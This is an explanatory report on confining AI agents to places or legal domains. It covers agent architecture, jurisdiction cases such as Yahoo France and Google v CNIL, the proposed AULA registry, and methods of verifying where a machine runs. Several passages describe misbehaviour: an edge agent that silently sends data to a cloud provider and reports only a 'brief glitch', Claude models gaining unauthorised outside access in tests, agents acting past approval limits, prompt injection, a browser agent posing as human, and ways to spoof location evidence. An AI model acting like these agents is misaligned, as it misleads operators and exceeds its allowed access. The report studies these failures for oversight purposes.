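# Geofencing and Domain Restriction as Controls on Autonomous Software Agents

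## What would it mean to confine a software agent to a place or a legal domain?

Geofencing and domain restriction limit what an autonomous software agent can do. Such an agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task by calling other programs and services, with little human intervention. A geofence is a technical control that lets something run or act only inside a geographic boundary. A domain restriction limits the actions, services, data or trading partners open to an agent, whether or not the limit follows a border. Governments and companies have long used similar controls on drones, exported technology, stored data and cryptocurrency payments. Their use on AI agents is recent and little research addresses it directly, so many conclusions are drawn by analogy with the older cases.

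People want such controls for several reasons. One is accountability. Different companies often build the model, the software around it and the finished product, and the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, an account of 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, concludes that no single entity is clearly responsible. If an agent were tied to a country, that country's courts could at least hear disputes about it. Another reason is sanctions law, which forbids dealings with listed people, firms and countries. An agent that picks its own suppliers could pay one of them before any employee has checked. Regulators also worry about privacy. Graham Turner's news summary describes a report by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on how agents might develop over the next two to five years. The ICO expects shopping agents to buy with a customer's payment details, and warns that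 it will be hard to determine which company in the supply chain is responsible for the data. A boundary might also limit harm, since an agent that goes wrong can damage only what it can reach.

### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and use of tools instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans a step, takes it, checks the result, adjusts and repeats. In Anthropic's example, an employee asks Claude, the company's model, to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude reads each photo, finds the amount and the vendor, and submits the claim through the employer's expense software. If the software flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive before trying again. That step isn't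 in any script, and the shared drive may be in a different country from the expense software.

The model only turns input into output. It runs on a host, which can mean the machine or the company that owns it. A separate program, the harness, runs the model in a loop. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that sits between the model's output and any external action, turns that output into tool calls, returns the results to the model, stores memory and holds back steps that need approval. Tools are the services the harness can call, such as a database, a browser or a payment system, and they have their own hosts.

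An agent needs credentials, such as passwords, keys or access tokens, to use its tools. These credentials often grant more access than the job requires. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents' accounts had permissions far beyond what any single task required, because the company's access system was designed for human employees with defined duties.

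The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for it. A counterparty is any business, service or other agent that it deals with. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), the model chooses each step as it goes, including any handover to another agent, and two runs of the same task may take different paths. The operator therefore cannot list every counterparty in advance, and the countries involved can change from one run to the next.

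### One agent in several places

A manufacturer in Germany might use a purchasing agent labelled "Germany only". The harness, the order system and the supplier database run in a data centre in Frankfurt. An American company serves the model from the United States, so at every step the harness sends data there that the model needs to choose the next action, such as prices, past orders and the names of staff. To buy sensors from a supplier in Singapore, the agent passes the job to a purchasing broker's agent.

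The example is invented, but its parts are ordinary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the 30 agents it documented depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, all from American companies.

The question "where is this agent?" has at least four answers.

| Sense of location | Answer in the example | What "Germany only" would require |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model computes | The United States | A model running on machines in Germany |
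| Where the tools and data sit | Frankfurt, though each request carries some data to the United States, and the order details go to the broker | No German data in requests that leave the country |
| Where the actions take effect | Singapore, where the supplier accepts the order, and Germany, where the money leaves and the goods arrive | Purchases from sellers in Germany only |
| Where the law can reach the responsible person | Germany for the manufacturer, the United States for the model's provider, unknown for the broker | A provider and a broker that German courts can reach |

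In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) give a similar list of countries whose law an AI system might be required to follow: where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects are located. They also ask who should choose among them, since legislators, courts, developers and users could all claim that authority, and note that the legal systems involved may conflict.

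The table simplifies even the location of the machine. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a distinction between the territory where a computer stands, the nationality of the company that runs it and the nationality of the company that made its chips. If the American provider served the model from a new data centre in Frankfurt, the computation would move to Germany, but an American company would still control it.

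The broker's location is unknown because of how the agents communicate. Agents from different firms can use Agent2Agent (A2A), a shared protocol under which each agent publishes a descriptive "card". The fields listed in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* include the agent's name, skills, web address and provider, but not its country, host location or governing law, although developers may add extensions. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lists "opaque execution" among its principles, meaning that agents cooperate without revealing their plans or how their tools work. The manufacturer's agent could therefore pass its order to a machine in any country and never learn which.

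### Three kinds of restriction

"Germany only" could mean a geofence, a domain restriction or a declared legal domain.

*Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal to the body that writes internet standards, defines geofencing as enforcing that agents and services run only on approved hosts within an approved boundary. A geofence for the purchasing agent might be a key to the payment system that works only on the Frankfurt machines. The definition covers only where software runs, so an agent that satisfied it could still place orders anywhere in the world.

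A domain restriction might limit an agent to 40 approved suppliers, cap each order at €10,000 and block access to personnel files. The supplier list could include a firm in Singapore and exclude one in Munich.

A declared legal domain is an operator's statement of which jurisdiction's rules its agent will work within. *AgentFacts* (2025), a proposed standard for describing agents, would put such statements into signed metadata, with compliance markers for several jurisdictions. A signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the agent behaves accordingly.

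Whether the example complies with "Germany only" depends on how the phrase is read. If it is a geofence around every part of the agent, the American model breaks it at the first step. If it restricts the agent to German sellers, the Singapore order breaks it. If it declares a legal domain, it may be true, since German companies can lawfully import sensors. Proof of location does not settle the legal reading either. Krishnan and colleagues leave open how to match a position on a map to a jurisdiction, including who would maintain the database linking the two and under what authority.

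### Network and hardware terms

Every connection to the internet has an IP address, a number that other machines use to send replies. Commercial databases match these numbers to countries, and websites use them to estimate where a visitor is. A proxy is a server that forwards someone else's traffic, so the recipient gets the proxy's address instead of the sender's. A virtual private network, or VPN, does the same through an encrypted tunnel. Krishnan and colleagues call location signals of this sort "trivially spoofed via VPNs or proxies". An IP address can also mislead when no one is trying to hide a location. When the purchasing agent visits a website, the harness makes the connection, so the website gets an address in Frankfurt, which doesn't show that the model is in the United States.

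Remote attestation lets a distant party check a machine's hardware and software. A security chip in the machine holds a secret key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The chip records a fingerprint of the software the machine has loaded and signs it, together with a fresh random number that prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. A verifier compares the signed fingerprint with the approved version, and a relying party, such as a bank or the issuer of a credential, uses the result to decide whether to grant access. Ordinary attestation does not report the machine's location. The draft by Krishnan and colleagues would add a location reading to the signed statement, but this would also require a reliable way to measure location.

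Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on suitable hardware. This can help or hinder geofencing. The manufacturer could install such a model in Frankfurt so that the computation happens there. But someone who wants to avoid every boundary could install the same model anywhere, and no provider could refuse them service. Ansari notes that open-weight models on private machines have no shared system through which anybody could monitor them.

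### Where a rule can take hold

The easiest way to restrict an agent is through its instructions, but this is also the weakest. The operator writes a rule such as "use only German services" into the text that the model reads before each task. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites test results for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When instructions were the only control, the rate of unauthorised tool calls was between 48.5 and 68.5 per cent. Listing the permitted tools in the instructions reduced it to between 4 and 37 per cent. The rate was zero when a separate program filtered the tools before the agent could discover them. Filtering tools does not confine an agent to a country, though, since a permitted web browser can reach a server anywhere.

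The host can apply a rule regardless of what the model outputs. The company that runs the Frankfurt machines can block every connection that isn't on an approved list, and some cloud providers let customers choose the region that serves a model. Neither measure applies to the broker's machines.

Controls on credentials reach further, because an agent needs credentials wherever it runs. Krishnan and colleagues describe a scheme in which an agent platform issues credentials for sensitive operations only after the machine is proven to be sound and inside the zone. Short-lived credentials also help, because a stolen or misplaced token soon stops working. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a study of standards for identifying agents, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency tells organisations to use short-lived tokens, keep a registry of trusted agents, and forbid one agent from passing its privileges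 to another without explicit authorisation. Under the last rule, the broker's agent would not inherit the manufacturer's power to make payments.

A counterparty can refuse to deal with an agent from outside the permitted domain if it knows what it is dealing with. The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, found that most of the agents it documented do not tell third parties by default that they are AI, and that only one, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically.

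Courts act after the fact, and they act on people and companies. Greenwood and Stern, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, an essay on the legal risks of agents, start from the rule that an agent's acts within its authority bind the principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. They advise users to define that authority clearly from the outset. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, observe that technical controls may determine which resources an agent can reach without settling the authority under which it acts. Current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. A court in Germany or Singapore would want to know who is responsible if the sensors never arrived.

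### How a boundary fails

Some failures are accidental. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that ran on local machines and normally sent no data outside. The experimenters gave one agent 109 kilobytes of sensor readings, more than its local model could hold. The model failed, and the agent's software silently switched to a cloud provider and sent it the data. Message traffic on the local network looked the same before and after, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". One forced test cannot show how often this happens, but the cause was an ordinary reliability feature. An operator in Frankfurt could install the same feature without noticing that it breaches the declaration. An attacker could also trigger it deliberately by overloading the local model.

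A dishonest operator is harder to stop, because it controls the host, the harness and the declaration. It could publish "Germany only" and run the agent elsewhere. Ansari rated twenty controls on the use of AI models and found that fifteen already had commercial technology in production, but those fifteen are ready only if the deployer cooperates. None of the twenty was adequate against a deployer with state-level capabilities.

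A dishonest user works inside an honest operator's system. An employee might tell the purchasing agent that a barred supplier is German, or split one large order into several that fall under the cap. Ansari also puts prompt injection in this category. Someone, who need not be a customer or an employee, hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a supplier's web page, and the model may follow them as if they came from the operator.

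An agent can also breach a boundary through its own conduct, even when everyone involved is honest. Liu describes agents that keep acting after the operator's intention has changed or after they have reached an explicit limit on what they may do without approval. In 2026 Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three of them to a misconfiguration that gave the models internet access. Both this human error and the models' own actions contributed to those three incidents.

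### Objections

Critics object first to the burden on firms. A firm that insists on German hosting may have to pay for separate capacity, give up the model it prefers, and negotiate with every supplier of tools. This argument draws on experience with ordinary cloud services, and measurements for agents would be needed to determine the size of the burden.

A further objection is that national boundaries for agents would divide the internet. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on China's system for identifying agents, notes that the European Union's electronic identity framework does not automatically accept an identity verified in China, and that no countries have agreed to recognise each other's agent identities. It argues that a country with a strong rule of law must not honour requests to trace an agent's owner from a country without one, unless there is equivalent due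 process. It predicts that the agent economy will split between these two groups of countries. If it is right, the German manufacturer's agent might be shut out of whole markets, even if the manufacturer had carefully documented the agent's location.

The objection most relevant to the design of these controls is that they can give false assurance. An auditor who inspected the data centre in Frankfurt would find the order system and the supplier database where the manufacturer said they were. The "Germany only" certificate would be accurate, but a customer who read it could still be wrong about where the model runs, which companies see the data and whom the agent pays.

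## Whose law applies to an agent that acts in several countries?

Several countries can apply their laws to a single act by an agent, and the operator cannot prevent this by choosing one country's law. Lawyers distinguish between a state's power to make rules about conduct, to hear disputes in its courts, and to enforce the outcome, for instance by seizing assets. A state's rules and judgments often apply to people abroad, but it can mostly enforce them only within its own borders, because its police and bailiffs cannot work in another country without that country's consent.

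### Grounds for claiming jurisdiction

The oldest basis for applying a state's law is territory, which means a state governs what people do inside its borders. German law therefore covers the payment that the manufacturer's purchasing agent makes from an account in Frankfurt, and Singaporean law covers the supplier's acceptance of the order in Singapore.

A law can apply to a person or company because of their nationality, wherever they act. American sanctions bind American companies abroad, so the American firm that serves the model would still have to obey them if it moved the computation to Frankfurt. A state may also order its own companies to hand over data they keep in another country.

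Under the effects principle, a state claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad that causes harm at home. Competition authorities use it against foreign cartels. If software agents running in Singapore agreed to raise the price of sensors sold in Germany, European authorities could bring a case even though none of them ran in Europe.

Targeting is narrower and depends on whether a business aimed at a country's market. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in it. Courts look at signs such as language, currency and delivery options. A website does not usually target people in a country just because they can open it.

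All four grounds rest on facts about where someone acted, who they are, whom they harmed or which customers they sought, and a declaration does not change those facts. The parties to a contract can choose the law that governs it, and courts usually respect the choice. But under the EU's Rome I Regulation, a business that directs its activities at a consumer's home country cannot use a choice of foreign law to remove the protection that country's mandatory rules give the consumer. A court may also apply certain overriding rules of its own country whatever the contract provides. Parties cannot choose which criminal or tax law applies to them, and their choice of law does not bind a stranger whom the agent injures, because the stranger never agreed to it.

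### The French Yahoo case

In 2000 Yahoo ran an auction site from California on which people sold Nazi memorabilia. The French Penal Code made it an offence to display such objects in France. The League Against Racism and Antisemitism and the French Union of Jewish Students sued Yahoo, and on 22 May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered the company to take all necessary measures to make access to the Nazi auctions impossible.

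Yahoo replied that a French court had no jurisdiction. It argued that its services were aimed at Americans, that its servers were in the United States, and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, would prevent enforcement there. The judge disagreed in the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), dated 20 November. He accepted that the site as a whole was directed mainly at Americans, given its goods, language, currency and delivery terms, but found that showing the objects in France broke French law and harmed the associations. He also found that Yahoo knew it was dealing with people in France, because it showed them advertising banners in French. He held that difficulty in enforcing the order in America did not remove the court's power to make it.

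Yahoo's other defence was that the order was technically impossible to obey. The judge appointed three experts, among them Vinton Cerf, a co-designer of the internet's core protocols. The French association of internet providers told them that 20.57 per cent of connections came through addresses not identifiable as French. According to a survey, 87 per cent of people who connected from home used a member of the association. The experts estimated that Yahoo could match about 70 per cent of French users' addresses to a provider in France, which is close to the identifiable share multiplied by the members' share (0.7943 × 0.87 = 0.69).

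The experts estimated the exceptions caused by international providers and private networks at around 20 per cent. AOL customers in France appeared to be in Virginia, where the network carrying their traffic had its headquarters. Large companies' private networks also hid users' real addresses, and some people deliberately hid theirs with "anonymizer" sites. For these users, the experts considered a sworn declaration of nationality, which a small file on the user's computer would record for later visits.

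Religion News Service (2000) and the BBC both reported that the experts expected the combined checks to block 90 per cent of French users. The improvement from 70 to 90 per cent therefore depended largely on users telling the truth. Both figures were estimates, not measurements of a working filter, and the experts warned that the 70 per cent figure might fall as more traffic went through tunnels and more providers became international. The judge still gave Yahoo three months to comply. After that, the BBC reported, it faced fines of 100,000 francs (about $12,940) a day.

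Yahoo then sued the two associations in the United States, in a case that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) lists as *Yahoo Inc v UEJF and LICRA*. A federal judge in California held in 2001 that American courts could not enforce the French orders. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2006 and ended the suit without deciding the free-speech question. Yahoo had meanwhile barred most Nazi items from its auctions.

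An agent can recreate the AOL problem even if no one is trying to hide their location. If a person in Paris uses a shopping agent hosted in Virginia, an auction site that blocks by IP address would receive a Virginia address and show the agent the forbidden items. The agent could then pass them on to the person in Paris.

### Google v CNIL

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) later had to decide how far a European duty reaches once it applies. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their names, a process called delisting or de-referencing. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, told Google to remove the links from every version of its search engine worldwide. Google removed them only from the versions for EU countries, such as google.fr, but offered to hide them from anyone searching from a member state, whichever version that person used.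 The CNIL rejected this and, according to the CJEU, fined Google €100,000.

According to an analysis on LexBlog, the court applied EU data protection law to Google LLC, an American company, because the search engine was inextricably linked to Google's activities in the Union. The remaining question was how far the duty extended geographically.

In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU held that EU law did not currently impose a duty to remove links from search results worldwide. The court reasoned that access to a link from outside the Union can have effects inside it, which would justify EU legislators in requiring worldwide removal, but that many other countries do not recognise a right to delisting or take a different approach to it. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019), Google instead had to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for all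 member states and discourage people in those states from reaching them through other versions. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that EU law does not forbid worldwide removal either. A national authority may still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

Legislators set the limit in this case by choice and had the power to go further. An operator that wrote its declaration around the present reach of EU law could find it out of date after one amendment. The two cases also show that courts accept imperfect boundaries. The French judge ordered blocking that experts expected to miss one user in ten, and the CJEU asked for measures that prevent or seriously discourage access. Both cases concerned websites, so they apply to agents only by analogy.

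### Rules that already reach agents

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, including agents. Under Article 2, it covers providers that place a system on the EU market and deployers established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers based elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. Suppose a firm in Singapore runs a recruitment agent labelled "Singapore only" to rank job applicants for an employer in Berlin. The employer uses the ranking in Germany, so the Act can apply to the Singapore firm even if every computation takes place in Singapore.

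This test is harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own steps. The Act's introductory text refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", but the operator may not know in advance where the output will go. If the Act does apply, how heavy the duties are depends largely on what the agent is used for. Recruitment, for example, is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and providers of systems for those uses must register them in an EU database. Blycha and colleagues think most agents probably fall outside that list.

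The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under its main rule on responsibility, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. An optional provision bars a party from relying on an action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the relying party knew, or should have known, this. If the manufacturer's agent ordered 100,000 sensors instead of 100, the supplier's knowledge of the usual order size could decide the matter. The model law has no force until a country enacts it, and it does not determine which country's courts should hear the dispute.

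American law also seeks to hold a person or company responsible for what an agent does. A client alert by the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the law as of mid-2026. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, an "electronic agent" can make a valid contract as long as its action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A 2025 California law bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still contest causation, foreseeability and how far others were at fault.

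But a user's permission may not be enough. In a case that Baker McKenzie describes, a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that entered customers' password-protected accounts and disguised its activity as human browsing. A district court provisionally banned the agent from the site and rejected the argument that an agent automatically inherits its user's right of access. The ban is on hold during an appeal. If the ruling stands, a website's terms could exclude an agent even when its user and operator meet every declared condition.

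Much remains unsettled even when the responsible company is known. Blycha and colleagues quote Anthropic's stock-market filing of November 2026, in which the company tells investors that it is "unclear whether, and under what circumstances" an agent's actions could bind its user. They also report legal scholar Noam Kolt's argument that an operator might reduce its liability by supervising its agent less, because in agency law a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal exercises. That incentive remains under the California law, although the law removes one excuse.

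Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law to identify harms to prevent, such as exceeding authority or acting disloyally, but they argue against applying it directly to software and look to engineering for remedies. One remedy is the programming interface through which an agent reaches a shop or bank, because the company that runs the interface can limit what any agent does there. This lets the shop or bank enforce its own country's rules without first deciding where the agent is.

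### What a declaration could do

A useful declaration would be more specific than "Germany only". It could name the company responsible for the agent and an address where a court can serve papers. It could also list the countries whose rules the operator has built into its controls, the activities covered, and the places where the model and tools run, and give an expiry date.

The declaration's legal force would depend on how people used it. In a contract between the manufacturer and its supplier, a false statement could entitle the supplier to damages or to end the agreement, but outsiders would gain no rights. A regulator could go further by making the declaration a condition of a licence. A bank that ran an agent outside its declared domain would then risk its licence even if no customer had lost money. That sanction would be strong, but it would apply only to businesses that need a licence.

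In court, a declaration would be evidence. Blycha and colleagues argue that an operator could hardly call an act unforeseeable if its own document had defined what the agent might do. They concede that this helps mainly against parties the operator has dealt with, since a defendant's document does not fix what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Other evidence can also outweigh a declaration. Yahoo described its service as American, but the French judge relied on the French banners.

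Counterparties such as banks could refuse to deal with an agent whose declaration was missing or unacceptable, but a declaration would help a bank only if the bank could check it. Some banks already block outside agents from customer accounts. Jeff McMillan, a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley whom Blycha and colleagues quote, explains that no agreed standards exist for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer authorised or deciding who is liable.

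### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues published the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a detailed proposal for such checks. Its first step is registration in a "home registry", which each country would eventually keep for the agents of people and companies domiciled there. The German manufacturer would therefore register its agent in Germany, even though the model runs in the United States. A cryptographic fingerprint would link the record to the software, and the record would link the software to an identified legal person. The public entry would contain no names, but the registrar would hold the person's identity and disclose it as local law allows.

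The operator would then attach documents that set out, partly in ordinary language and partly in code, what the agent may do. These can include a "legal context clause", the part of AULA closest to a declared legal domain. The clause lists the countries and types of activity in which the agent acts and cites the relevant statutes, regulations and court decisions. Before each governed act, a component outside the model checks the proposal against the documents. It can allow the act, deny it, send it to a responsible person or forward it to the system that holds the agent's full legal record.

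The counterparty's country and the type of data help determine which legal provisions apply to each act. For the sensor order, AULA would need current law from Singapore. Singapore's online statute service offers no published interface for software, so AULA would have to work from the published text. Code can handle a fixed spending limit, but a human reviewer or another model would have to interpret a duty to act reasonably.

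Blycha and colleagues give a sample of the record that a counterparty checks. An agent with authority to spend up to 50,000 Australian dollars on data licences asks to make a purchase for 12,000. The counterparty's software allows the purchase after confirming that the agent is registered, that the documents behind its authority are in force, that no delegated power exceeds its source, that no revocation applies and that the purchase is within scope. Apart from the currency, the only sign of a country in either message is the code "AU" in the identifiers. No field gives the location of the model or its tools. A supplier could learn from the exchange whether someone is responsible for the order, but not whether a "Germany only" agent runs in Germany.

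If the operator revoked the agent's authority, AULA would invalidate the agent's credentials and any it had passed to other agents, but some counterparties might not learn of the revocation immediately. Under common law, a principal can remain bound to someone who deals with its agent in good faith without knowing that the authority has ended. The credential's expiry date limits how long an uninformed counterparty could keep accepting the credential. In the sample, that date is more than three months after the purchase.

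AULA is still a proposal with an unfinished message format, and its central claims are unproven. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a formal proof that authority cannot grow as agents delegate it, and an account of the attacks the system must withstand. Simulations comparing AULA with existing controls are under way, but no results have appeared yet. An operator could also run an unregistered agent on its own hardware, and AULA would stop that agent only where counterparties refused to deal with it. Making registration a condition of using a national digital identity would require new legislation. Two companies with a commercial interest in the architecture, Nooriam and LexChip, have filed provisional patent applications on it, and Nooriam currently maintains its protocols.

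### Duties and territory

A geofence may be the wrong tool for enforcing a legal domain, because a legal domain is a set of duties rather than an area on a map. Yahoo's server in California was showing the same auction lawfully to Americans and unlawfully to people in France, and moving the server would not have changed what French law required. Knowing an agent's exact position would not determine its duties, even if map coordinates were linked to jurisdictions.

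Supporters of territorial controls can argue that states already license by territory. Blycha and colleagues point out that a company must register before it trades, a vehicle before it uses public roads and a ship before it makes an international voyage. These examples show that a state can require registration before entry, but not that registration keeps anything in one place. A car's number plate helps the police find its owner, but a German driver in France must still obey French speed limits. A ship remains subject to the law of its flag state at sea and must also follow local rules in port.

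Unlike drivers and captains, who usually know when they have entered another country, an agent's operator may not know when the agent has done so, and one order can involve three countries at once. Territory can still trigger a duty when the agent's software can detect something tied to a place, such as a delivery address, a customer's residence or the country of a bank account. The manufacturer could require customs and sanctions checks whenever a seller is outside the EU, wherever the model runs.

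Some evidence suggests that software can apply different rules in different jurisdictions. Blycha and colleagues describe a study by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who put a layer of fixed rules around four leading models that gave public-sector advice in two Australian states. The layer improved every model across about 12,600 scored responses, and the researchers moved it from one state to the other by changing a configuration file. But they excluded agents from their recommendations, and giving advice in one reply is much simpler than placing an order across three legal systems.

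The objection therefore holds against any certificate that treats a machine's location as proof of lawful conduct. It is weaker against rules that use territory to trigger a particular duty. Some duties do depend on where the machine is, including requirements to store data inside a country and controls on where companies may send advanced chips. For those duties, a regulator needs evidence of location that does not rely on the operator's word.

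## How can anyone prove where a computation is running?

A distant party can estimate a computer's location from its network address, satellite or mobile-phone signals, or the time it takes to reply. These methods differ mainly in how easily the computer's owner can interfere with them. An owner can change a network address in minutes but cannot make a reply travel faster than light. Researchers have tried these methods on servers and graphics chips (GPUs), the processors that run most AI models, but the experiments described here did not involve agents. Their results apply to an agent only while it runs on the tested machine.

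### Network addresses

An IP address lookup relies on a database and doesn't measure anything about the machine. A website has to trust the company that compiled the database, and that company depends on what network operators report. A proxy or VPN defeats the method, and an ordinary private network can too, as it did with AOL customers in the Yahoo case.

Operators' reports can also be wrong. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed connections to a rented machine from 169 measurement devices with registered positions. One device registered far away got a reply in less than a millisecond, which is physically impossible over that distance. They attributed this to an error in the registered position.

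A cloud provider's region label, such as "Frankfurt", is also just a claim. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues said in *IETF 125 — RATS WG Presentation* that such labels provide "zero cryptographic assurance". Many customers may reasonably accept a large provider's word because it has contracts and a reputation to protect, but a regulator that suspects the provider needs other evidence. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, would use address records and traces of the route that data take only to cross-check other measurements.

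### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver measures when signals arrive from several satellites and calculates its position from the differences. A verifier who relies on this position has to trust the receiver and the path from the antenna to the computer, but the computer's owner usually controls both. The owner could mount an antenna in Frankfurt and send its readings to a machine in another country.

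Most civilian satellite signals carry no proof of origin, so a cheap programmable radio can imitate them. *D-GATE* (2023), a design for controlling where and when data may be used, acknowledges that an attacker could falsify GPS data without replacing the receiver module. Europe's Galileo system now signs its navigation messages. Krishnan and colleagues call this the strongest countermeasure available to civilians and name a GPS equivalent, GAIA, for the GPS III satellites. They also suggest comparing several satellite systems and rejecting sudden jumps in position.

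A signature prevents an attacker from forging a signal, but the attacker can still record a genuine one and replay it elsewhere a moment later. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that detecting such replays may require a secure clock near the chip.

### Mobile networks

A mobile carrier has to know which base station serves each phone or modem, so it can sign a statement of the device's approximate location. Krishnan and colleagues prefer a position that the carrier derives from its own equipment and supplies through CAMARA, a programming interface for mobile networks. If the modem reported its own cell instead, a fake base station could give it a false cell identity.

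The verifier then has to trust the carrier. Intruders who gain access to the older signalling systems between carriers can manipulate location records, and a thief who steals the carrier's signing key can forge statements. Someone could also coerce a carrier into signing a false statement. Krishnan and colleagues therefore treat a carrier's statement as supporting evidence and want a second, independent source for sensitive uses.

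The carrier locates the modem, not the computer. One draft cryptographically links the modem's identifiers to the computer's security chip. This shows that the two are registered as a pair, but not that they are in the same building.

### Reply times

Timing is the hardest method for the owner to cheat. The verifier uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known positions. As in remote attestation, a landmark sends the machine a fresh random number, and the machine signs it with a secret key and returns it. The landmark also records how long the exchange took.

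According to *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026), Brands and Chaum introduced timed challenges of this kind in 1994. *D-GATE* traces attempts to locate computers by network delay back to 2001. These attempts include a 2013 framework by Gondree and Peterson for tying a cloud customer's data to a location.

The calculation is short. Let *d* be the distance to the machine, *t* the time for the round trip and *v* the highest speed at which the signal can travel. The signal covers the distance twice, so 2*d* cannot exceed *v* × *t*, which gives

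*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the machine can be at most 100 km from the verifier for each millisecond of round-trip time. Detours, congestion and the time the machine spends on its answer all lengthen the round trip, so the true distance is usually well below this limit. Radio signals travel through air almost as fast as light in a vacuum, so a verifier who suspects a private radio link should allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time.

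Suppose the manufacturer with the "Germany only" purchasing agent says its order system runs in Frankfurt. A verifier has landmarks in Hamburg, Munich and Frankfurt, and the replies take 5, 4 and 0.6 milliseconds. The machine must be within 500 km of Hamburg, 400 km of Munich and 60 km of Frankfurt.

| Possible site | Distance from Hamburg (limit 500 km) | Distance from Munich (limit 400 km) | Distance from Frankfurt (limit 60 km) |
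|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 390 km | 300 km | Under 20 km |
| Prague | 490 km | 300 km | 410 km |
| Paris | 750 km | 680 km | 480 km |

The Hamburg and Munich landmarks exclude Paris but not Prague. The Frankfurt landmark excludes both. It is also enough on its own to show that the machine is in Germany, because it places the machine within 60 km of the city, and no foreign border is that close. This would still be true if the assumed signal speed were 150 km per millisecond, which would raise the limit to 90 km.

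An owner can always add delay by holding back or rerouting a reply. If the machine waited 5 milliseconds before answering the Frankfurt landmark, the limit would grow from 60 to 560 km, and Prague would again be a possible location. The owner cannot make the machine look nearer than it is, because no reply can arrive before the signal has made the trip. Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a fast reply proves that a machine is close, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away. To show that a machine is outside a forbidden country, the verifier therefore needs a fast reply to a landmark somewhere else. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume a machine is in a restricted location whenever the measurements cannot rule that out.

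Some systems replace the physical limit with an estimate based on how long data usually take to travel over the public internet. This narrows the area where the machine could be but gives a weaker guarantee. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner could make a machine seem closer than it is by renting private fibre, which avoids the usual detours and congestion. The owner might also move the estimated position altogether by speeding up replies to some landmarks and delaying others. The physical limit doesn't have this weakness, as long as the verifier assumes the right maximum speed.

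### How precise is timing in practice?

Precision depends mostly on having a landmark nearby. Alpay and Alpay first timed connections between 30 landmarks and a rented machine that was claimed to be in Sofia. The tightest limit put the machine within 3,168 km of a landmark. The test rejected nine of eleven false sites, including New York and Mumbai, but accepted Reykjavik.

In another run, Alpay and Alpay used 169 measurement devices from the public RIPE Atlas network to contact a machine with an Nvidia B200 GPU. They discarded the one device that gave an impossible reading. Measurements from the rest placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all eleven false sites. The nearest device got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was at most 79 km away from it. For a machine with an older V100 GPU, the closest useful device was farther away, and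 measurements from 167 devices narrowed the location only to within 270 km. These were real measurements, but Alpay and Alpay did not test a host that was trying to deceive them.

According to *VerLoc* (2021), a design for locating machines without a central authority, accuracy of tens of kilometres is good enough in most cases to identify a country. That would be enough to show that a machine in Frankfurt is in Germany, but not to show the same for one in Freiburg, which is roughly 20 km from France.

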